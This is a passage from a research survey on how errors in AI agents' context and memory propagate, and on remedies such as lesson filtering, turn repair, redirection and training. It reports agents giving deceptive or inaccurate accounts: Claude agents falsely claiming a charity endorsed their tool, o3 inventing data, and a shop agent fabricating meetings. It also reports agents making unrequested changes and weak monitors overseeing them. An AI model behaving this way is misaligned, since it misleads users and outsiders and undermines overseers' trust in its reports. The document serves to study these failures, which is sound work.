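Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, check each lesson before it enters the memory. After a run, a model selects up to five decisions that mattered, labels each as good or bad in hindsight, and writes a lesson from each one. Their system, Anchor, then returns to the decision and calculates how likely the agent is to choose each possible action, with and without the lesson in its context.

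A lesson has to pass two tests. First, it must change the probabilities of the agent's actions by more than a small amount, since otherwise it only takes up space. Second, a lesson from a good decision must make that action more likely and keep it as the agent's first choice, while a lesson from a bad decision must make the action less likely or make another action the first choice.

Yin and colleagues examined 2,785 lessons on ALFWorld and found that most hardly changed the agent's choice of action. Some of the others made a bad decision more likely or a good one less likely. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 61.2% of new ALFWorld tasks without memory and 73.4% when it stored every lesson. Removing only the lessons with little effect raised the success rate to 74.9%, and also removing those that made decisions worse raised it to 96.3%.

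Anchor would probably have rejected the lamp rule if it had replayed the moment before the agent picked up the pencil. The rule makes picking up the pencil seem unnecessary, so it should lower the probability of the action that completed the task.

The check works less well for lessons that are correct in their original task but wrong in others. The lesson about answering text messages would pass, because replying was the right decision in its original task. Anchor also relies on a model's judgment of which decisions were good. On ALFWorld, it compares only the first token of each action, so it can distinguish "take" from "open" but not taking the pencil from taking the vase. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers of closed models don't make available.

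## Observations of deployed agents

In ordinary use, nobody plants the error, so someone has to find the false text in the agent's context or memory and then show that the agent acted on it. Few published accounts do both.

### False goals in a Pokémon game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue on a Twitch livestream. The harness kept the agent's recent actions in its context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of its current goals.

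A mistaken belief about the game could get into both the goals and the summaries, where the agent kept reading it. Google's researchers call this "context poisoning" and write that it could take a very long time to undo. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* took the term from them. The agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. It also sometimes let all its Pokémon faint instead of finding its way out of a place. Having them all faint costs half the player's money but moves the player to the nearest Pokémon Center.

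Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations. This safeguard sometimes made things worse, and the researchers name it as one source of the agent's fixations. The critic may have accepted the false entries because it was the same model reading the same text.

The report's most detailed example is Gemini 2.5 Pro's search for an item that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. The player has to give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine, but in later remakes the guard wants an item called Tea. Gemini spent many hours looking for the Tea. The mistake came from its training data, and the report doesn't establish whether a stored goal kept the search going or the model kept making the same mistake afresh, which makes the example harder to classify. In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a newcomer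 and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several errors of this sort.

The agent also tended to repeat old actions once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, though Google's researchers call this observation anecdotal. The repetition could reflect imitation or just the length of the context. The researchers do not report how often the repetition or context poisoning occurred.

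### A rejection remembered as an endorsement

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents based on different models share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals on the internet. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a case in which several Claude agents promoted an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered their emails, and it sent separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

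Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer, the charity, must have reviewed the tool before declining it. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the agents made increasingly strong claims, writing that Heifer found the tool valuable, that a senior director had tested it, and that the charity had adopted it.

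Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly. Its memory, which the harness includes in every prompt, contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim. But Opus 4.1 later told outsiders that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

This record is unusually complete, from the first misreading to its storage and later use. But the agents might have exaggerated without the false entry. When they promoted a puzzle game to journalists, they had no earlier false claim to build on, and most of them started out accurately. After about five to ten emails, they began to invent users and testimonials. The false entry explains why they lied about Heifer in particular, but not why they tended to exaggerate. Their own earlier emails may have led to exaggeration in later ones, as earlier errors led to later errors in the running-sum experiments, but nobody reran the campaign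 with those emails removed.

Tekofsky also reports that OpenAI's o3 often invented placeholder data, such as a name for a Twitter account, and later forgot that it was made up. The suspected cause is that the agent loses the note marking the data as a placeholder when it compresses its memory. Tekofsky reports that o3 did this much more than the other agents but gives no figures.

### False entries in agents' notes

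In *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, the software developer חן (Hen) published the database entries behind a similar error. In April 2026, Hen asked a personal agent about Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model with restricted access. The agent replied that the model was only folklore. The program that summarised their conversations stored this denial in three entries labelled "fact". Four days later, in a new session, the agent gave the same false answer.

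The entries may not have caused the second answer. The model had already denied that Mythos existed when its memory held no such claim, presumably because its training data was too old, and it could have done so again without the entries. Hen could have tested this by deleting them and asking the question several more times. The case does show how easily a guess can be stored as fact. A local model was supposed to verify claims, but it had stopped working, and the system saved the claims anyway.

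In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. The agent kept notes because the full history was too long for its context. On 31 March 2025, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project. The next morning it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Later that day, its notes described a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. The agent repeated this story to employees and then returned to normal. Reusing the false entry may even have helped it stop claiming to be human. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered.

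The shop also had the opposite problem, in which a correct decision didn't last. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but offered them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase. By then the agent used newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. These changes overlapped, so their individual effects can't be separated in the sales figures. Anthropic also added a manager based on the same model. Like Gemini's critic, it was a poor check on the agent, approving lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

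### Eight months of one agent's memory

Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, reports on a coding agent that worked on a single project for eight months. Early on, in three consecutive sessions, the agent proposed building a part of the program that already existed, although the documents describing it were in the context every time. Helwig concludes that memory can fail in two opposite ways, with the agent either ignoring a correct record or acting on an outdated one. Telling the agent to trust its notes helps with the first problem but worsens the second.

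Helwig's record contains no traced case of the agent reusing a false note, but it wasn't designed to find one. For the last two months, Helwig monitored the small programs that save and retrieve memories. They ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, mostly because of problems like unreadable characters or a locked database. If the agent saved a false note and later retrieved it without a technical problem, the monitoring would count both steps as successes.

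The agent and Helwig also reviewed 340 notes that a model had proposed about past decisions and failed approaches, and kept only 106. Helwig doesn't say how many of the rejected notes were false. Helwig has published a plan to switch off the memory's reminders for 14 days and count how often the agent proposes work that already exists. That would test whether correct reminders help, but it wouldn't measure how much harm false notes do.

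### Software issue reports

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used bug reports from GitHub to build a test with 22 types of fault. In one report, a user misspelled a word, the model copied the misspelling into a tool name, and the program crashed because no such tool existed. This is a real case of a model carrying an error from its context into an action, but the error came from the user, and the crash stopped the error from spreading further.

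Most of the other reports concern faults in tools. For example, a database filter with a misleading description returned every record instead of the requested ones, without any warning. An agent could easily draw a false conclusion from such a result, but the report's summary contains no example of this. A few of the reports are about benchmarks, not deployed agents.

Zhou and colleagues chose the reports to match their fault types, so the collection can't show how common each fault is. In their own test of 21 models, typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while temporary tool failures lowered it by about 30%. The misspelled tool name was a real failure, but probably not a typical result of a typo.

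### Misbehaviour in Meta's coding agents

Measuring how often problems occur requires a large sample of ordinary use, which *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) drew from Meta, where thousands of developers use coding agents. The researchers first read hundreds of runs that developers had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. A language model then looked for these kinds of problems in about 42,800 runs sampled over five weeks and found at least one problem in 29.2% of the runs. The table also gives separate figures for two models.

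| Problem | All sampled runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Agent kept making faulty tool calls | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Agent made changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Agent got stuck in a loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

These figures are approximate because the researchers required only that at least 80% of the flagged cases be real. Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often, although developers may have given the two models different tasks.

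Loops and repeated tool failures are the categories closest to error propagation. They include cases where agents repeat a malformed call or keep failing to fix an error they introduced. But Nanda and colleagues did not test whether the earlier attempts in the context caused the repetition.

They also built a system, Wink, to correct agents during a run. At regular intervals, a second model reads the run so far. If it finds one of the problems, it writes advice, which the harness adds to the agent's context without showing it to the developer. The agent can keep working during the check.

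A language model judged that agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs with a single intervention and 79.1% of those with several. The first figure is inflated because an agent that fails to recover is likely to receive another intervention and be counted in the second group. Over all 10,554 runs, the rate was 84.9%. This rate doesn't measure Wink's effect, because some agents would have recovered without advice, as Nanda and colleagues saw when the advice arrived late.

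Two comparisons with untreated runs show a much smaller benefit. In the first, Wink checked all the agents but gave advice to only some of them. It found a problem in 18.6% of checks on agents that got no advice and 15.1% of checks on those that did. The difference is probably real, but its reported significance is overstated, because the calculation treats about 8,000 checks as independent when they came from 1,470 runs.

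The second comparison was a 15-day trial that split Meta's traffic in half. With Wink, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These reductions are useful at Meta's scale, but the trial did not measure whether the agents' code was correct.

The trial is good evidence that Wink helps a little, but it can't measure how much harm an agent's earlier errors do, because Wink adds advice and leaves those errors in the context. In a sample of runs that did not recover, 37% of the failures came from agents ignoring the advice.

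### How these errors differ from planted ones

Experimenters usually plant a wrong number, label or action. The errors in the AI Village and the shop were harder to check, because they concerned what an email meant or whether a meeting had happened. An agent can check a sum by redoing it, but to check whether a charity endorsed its tool, it would have to go back to the original email.

Errors in deployed agents also spread to several places. The Pokémon agent could have the same false belief in its goals and summaries, Hen's database stored one denial in three entries, and the AI Village agents passed the Heifer claim to each other. Deleting one copy of an error leaves the others, so most controlled experiments, which put the error in one place, may underestimate how hard it is to remove.

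The real cases are also harder to interpret than experiments with planted errors. The model often wouldn't make a planted error by itself, so if it repeats one, the planted text is the likely cause. The Tea and Mythos mistakes came from what the model had or hadn't learned in training, so it could have made them again with an empty memory. The closest thing to a clean-history control on real conversations comes from Huang and colleagues, who removed chatbots' earlier replies.

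The published cases are also a biased sample. People write about an agent that claims to wear a blazer because the story is funny, and programmers report bugs that crash their software. Experiments with controlled tool faults suggest that agents, too, notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values. The billing agent's note about rounding would attract little attention. If its invoices were a cent off, the company might not notice for months, and might then fix the code without finding the note.

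## Trials of ways to stop errors carrying over within a task

The best time to stop the billing agent's error was during the first task, before the agent saved it in a note. A developer can change the history the model reads, label parts of it as doubtful, or train the model to handle mistakes better. The crudest changes to the history, such as using a sliding window or leaving out the model's own replies, also remove work the model may need. Newer methods try to remove only the errors.

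### Replacing the history with a verified summary

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) simulated 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory supplies and project schedules. At every turn, the user reported new events and asked a question, such as how many crates of a part warehouse B now held. A program tracked the true state and calculated the correct answer. In one version, the model received the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it received only the latest message and the program's summary of the state before that message.

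| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

With the full history, accuracy collapsed even in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions don't explain the collapse. Accuracy after turn 20 in these conversations was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary.

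But the comparison is only weak evidence about error propagation, because the summary changes several things at once. It removes the model's wrong answers, and by the last turn it has also shortened the prompt from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The task gets easier too, since the model only has to apply the latest message to the summary, whereas with the full history it has to combine up to 100 turns of deliveries and transfers. Şenol acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects. A third version that kept the full conversation but corrected every earlier answer would show how much harm the wrong answers did.

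A separate test on 48 short arithmetic problems comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's replies. Leaving out those replies while keeping all the user's messages raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90% and Mistral 7B's from 6% to 35%, although this also shortened the context.

In the long conversations, the program that wrote the summary had an exact record of every event. In a real company, a stock database or an accounting ledger could provide that record. For the billing agent, the harness could copy the numbers of passed and skipped tests straight from the test program, so the summary would still show that three tests were skipped. But no program records whether the rounding fix is right, so the agent would have to write that part itself. Şenol expects summaries written by a model to do worse.

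A model can even add errors while summarising. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a training run in which a summary made during compaction apparently contained invented instructions, including a persona that valued nature above human civilisation. The next summary left the persona out, and OpenAI saw no effect on the model's work. OpenAI says the behaviour was extremely rare and didn't occur in the run that produced the final Astra model. A false statement about the task could enter a summary in the same way, and would be harder to spot than a strange persona.

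A system also cannot safely wait for signs of trouble before it replaces the history, because a model that starts from a wrong total can make the same error every time. Şenol sampled several answers from GPT-4o-mini for each prompt. As accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the answers became more alike in wording, and the rate of agreement between them fell only from 79% to 64%.

### Finding the faulty turn

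When a conversation fails, most of its turns may still be sound. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, present a method called Loci that estimates which of an assistant's past interpretations was wrong. It starts from a list of everything the user might want. Each interpretation rules out some items on the list, and when the user rejects a proposal, the assistant must have ruled out the right item at some point. The probability that interpretation i is wrong is

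cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over every item x that interpretation i rules out

where b(x) is the probability, after the rejection, that the user wants x.

Suppose a travel assistant has recorded a departure time, a price limit and a preference for direct flights, and the user rejects its proposal. Of the three other flights on the list, two conflict only with the recorded departure time and one only with the price limit. If nothing else favours any of them, the recorded departure time is wrong with probability 2/3 and the price limit with probability 1/3. A flight that conflicts with two requirements counts for less, because the assistant would have had to make two mistakes. If each interpretation is 90% reliable, it counts one ninth as much as a flight that conflicts with one requirement, in the simplest version of the model.

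Loci then deletes the most suspect interpretation if its probability of error is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise leaves the record unchanged.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on guessing games like Twenty Questions. In some games they planted the errors, and in others Llama 3.1 8B made its own while talking freely with a simulated user. The table shows how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed, on average, after its first failure.

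| Method | Planted errors, everyday categories | Planted errors, 200 bird species | Model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 |
| Check the latest turns first | 13.8 | 25.8 | 20.2 |
| Loci, always check | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| Loci, always delete | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 |
| Loci, check or delete as needed | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |

Starting again took the most questions because the assistant had to ask everything again and could make new mistakes. Deleting without checking also took many questions in the games with planted errors, especially with 200 birds to choose from. The method in the last row has a small advantage over the others because Morosini and colleagues tuned its thresholds on other games from the same category.

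The best choice depends on how easily the assistant can recover lost information. In a test with hotel and restaurant bookings, a single reliable question could recover any deleted requirement, and always deleting took less effort than checking selectively.

Llama 3.1 8B was poor at identifying its own mistakes. Recovery took 41% fewer steps on average with Loci than when the model selected which of its interpretations to check.

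The method needs a list of possible goals that includes the right one, a user who doesn't change their mind, reliable checks, and a clear sign of failure. A booking assistant may meet all of these requirements, but a coding agent can't list every program its user might want.

### Redirecting failed reasoning

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, repair a model's reasoning on a single problem. Their method has four steps:

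1. The model attempts a mathematics problem, and a small classifier estimates whether the answer is right.
2. If the answer looks wrong or is missing, a second small network chooses a paragraph break, and the harness discards everything after it.
3. The harness ends the model's turn there and adds "Resolve this concisely." as a new message from the user.
4. The model continues from that point, within the original limit on length.

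To see where failed attempts become hard to rescue, Jeon and colleagues first had Qwen3 4B continue its own failed attempts from ten different points. It often succeeded from the early points, but in the examples shown its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. This fits error propagation, because the model could solve the problem until its context contained a certain stretch of its own reasoning.

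Across four reasoning models and six mathematics benchmarks, redirection raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. It worked only when the instruction came as a new user message. Inserting the same instruction into the model's own reasoning did little, as did inserting "wait" or the unrelated word "turtle". Tsui found that "Wait" removed most of the self-correction blind spot, but in models without reasoning training. Reasoning models already write such words often, which may be why adding one more made little difference.

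Jeon and colleagues conclude that the new turn makes the model treat the text as an outside instruction. But the new turn also closes the scratchpad the model was writing in. For the DeepSeek model, the harness inserts an empty scratchpad, so the model goes straight to its answer. Even an empty user message raised accuracy in all three models they tested this way.

Much of the gain may come from getting the model to finish within the token limit. The DeepSeek model often reached the 8,192-token limit before it gave an answer. When the limit was raised to about 24,000 tokens, both Qwen3 models did just as well with ordinary independent attempts, and the DeepSeek model's gain shrank to 7 points.

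The trial also suggests that discarding good reasoning does little harm here. When the researchers redirected every attempt, including those that looked right, accuracy was 55.2%, almost the same as with selective redirection. The full mathematics problem stays in the context, so the model can redo the discarded reasoning. An agent that discarded the record of a slow database search would have to run the search again.

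### Warnings about where text came from

A harness can also leave the history as it is and add labels. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a talk from the software company Arcade.dev, Argha describes several labels for notes that one agent leaves for another. Each note comes after a warning that another agent wrote it and that it may be out of date. A footer records the author and date. An anchor records which version of the project's files the agent had when it wrote the note, so the system can detect later changes to them.

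Arcade.dev reports that such warnings reduced one kind of contamination, but the talk's description doesn't give the models, tasks or number of trials, so the result is weak evidence. In Li and colleagues' simulated attacks, a warning in the agent's instructions lowered the success rate by about a third. AAIF, an industry group, argues in an article about the talk that a warning is a poor security boundary. It suggests that an agent's trust in a note should depend on what the agent will use it for. For example, a note that is good enough for writing an explanation may not justify a change to a live system.

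The footer, like a digital signature, can't show that the billing agent's note is false. The anchor would show no change if nobody had edited the files since. The general warning could help only if it led the agent to rerun the tests and read the full output.

### Training with single-turn answers as anchors

Developers who control a model's weights can train it to depend less on its earlier replies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, collected conversations in which a model did worse with instructions split across messages than it would have done with a single complete message, and trained it to write a better final reply.

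The training uses reinforcement learning. For each conversation, the model writes G final replies, and each reply earns

reward = V + A/G

V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A is the anchor, which measures how natural the reply would be for the original model if it had seen the complete problem in one message:

A = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pₜ is the probability the original model assigns to the reply's t-th token after reading the complete problem. A reply that builds on a mistake made earlier in the conversation would usually score low, because nothing in the complete problem leads to that mistake. Since A is never more than 1, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

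Chen and colleagues trained four small open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They then tested the models on mathematics and coding tasks in which facts arrived one at a time, and on mathematics problems in which the user gave wrong numbers and then corrected them. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, reached 60%, so the anchor accounts for about a quarter of the gain. The training carried over to code in all four models. For example, Qwen3 4B's accuracy on split coding tasks rose from 37% to 55%.

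Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how often earlier replies cause failures. They used GPT-4o to classify the cause of failure in conversations that ended in a wrong answer. It attributed 70–90% of these failures to earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last turn.

This figure probably overestimates error propagation, because it includes earlier replies that seemed correct but misled the model later. The researchers also used only problems that the model usually solved from a single complete message, which leaves out many that it lacked the skill to solve. GPT-4o judged each conversation without evidence of what would have happened with different earlier replies. When Li and colleagues made the earlier replies neutral, only about half of the failed conversations succeeded, some probably by luck.

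### Training from failed openings

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a model to recover from its own bad starts. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each of about 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. They selected 2,147 problems that it almost always solved and took one of its rare failed attempts at each. They cut each failed attempt at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there.

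Training on problems with failed openings raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the failed openings left it at 40.7%, so the gain came from the openings. Training on an equal number of new, harder problems raised accuracy to 44.0%, but it did not make the model better at recovering from failed openings.

To measure recovery on 131 problems, Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30% of one of its own attempts, either failed or successful, and let it finish.

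| Opening | Original model | Trained from failed openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| From a failed attempt | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| From a successful attempt | 70.3% | 65.5% |

The trained model gained 8.6 points after bad openings but lost 4.8 points after good ones. On these figures, it does better overall only if more than about 36% of openings are bad (4.8 / (4.8 + 8.6)). This calculation is rough because each model continued its own attempts, but it suggests that an agent whose history is mostly correct could lose more from distrusting it than it gains from catching the occasional error.

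### Costs and conditions

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified summary | A program that tracks the true state | Building that program for each task | Anything the program doesn't track |
| Repairing a turn | A list of possible goals and a clear failure | A question to the user for each check | Correct interpretations deleted by mistake |
| Redirected reasoning | A classifier that spots likely failures | A second, partial attempt | Reasoning after the cut |
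| Source warnings | A record of who wrote each note | Extra text in the context | Good notes, if the agent becomes too wary |
| Single-turn anchors | Access to the weights and a complete version of each problem | A training run | Little in the tests so far |
| Training from failed openings | Access to the weights and answers that a program can check | Many attempts per problem, then a training run | Some of the benefit of a good start |

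On one benchmark with Qwen3 4B, redirecting up to 16 attempts took 15% less time than making 32 independent ones. Kim and colleagues also still reached 44.3% when they cut every failed attempt at its halfway point instead of searching for the best place to cut.

A company that rents a closed model can't use either training method in this form because both require access to the weights. It can still change the history and the labels, but only for errors that something outside the model can detect.

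### Should an agent's errors stay visible?

Deleting a mistake stops the model from copying it, but also removes the evidence that an approach failed, so the agent may try that approach again. Anthropic's coding agent keeps a record of unresolved bugs when it compacts its history, presumably for this reason. Both concerns could be valid if a model learned from errors that come with feedback and imitated only those that don't.

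In experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated reckless advice when it appeared as worked examples, but not when a label marked the same answers as bad. Agents also noticed explicit error messages far more often than plausible wrong values.

Feedback doesn't always work, however. In Chen and colleagues' correction test, the user explicitly replaced each wrong number, yet the models still got 19–41% of the problems wrong before the extra training. They attribute such failures to models sticking to their old reasoning after a correction. All four models did better on this test than on mathematics problems whose facts arrived one at a time, so the corrections evidently had some effect. But the comparison is loose, because the correction test began with a complete problem. The errors in the test also came from the user, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to correct.

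Feedback can also be too vague to help if it shows that an attempt failed but not which part caused the failure. For example, a user's rejection of a flight shows that the assistant made a mistake but not which requirement it got wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the model had feedback on which programs had failed but still turned their shared bug into a rule.

The case for keeping an error in the agent's context is therefore strongest when the feedback identifies the mistake. If the billing agent learned only that its fix had failed, it might look for the fault in the wrong part of the program again, whereas a report from the harness that the three rounding tests had never run would give it reason to doubt its claim that all tests passed.
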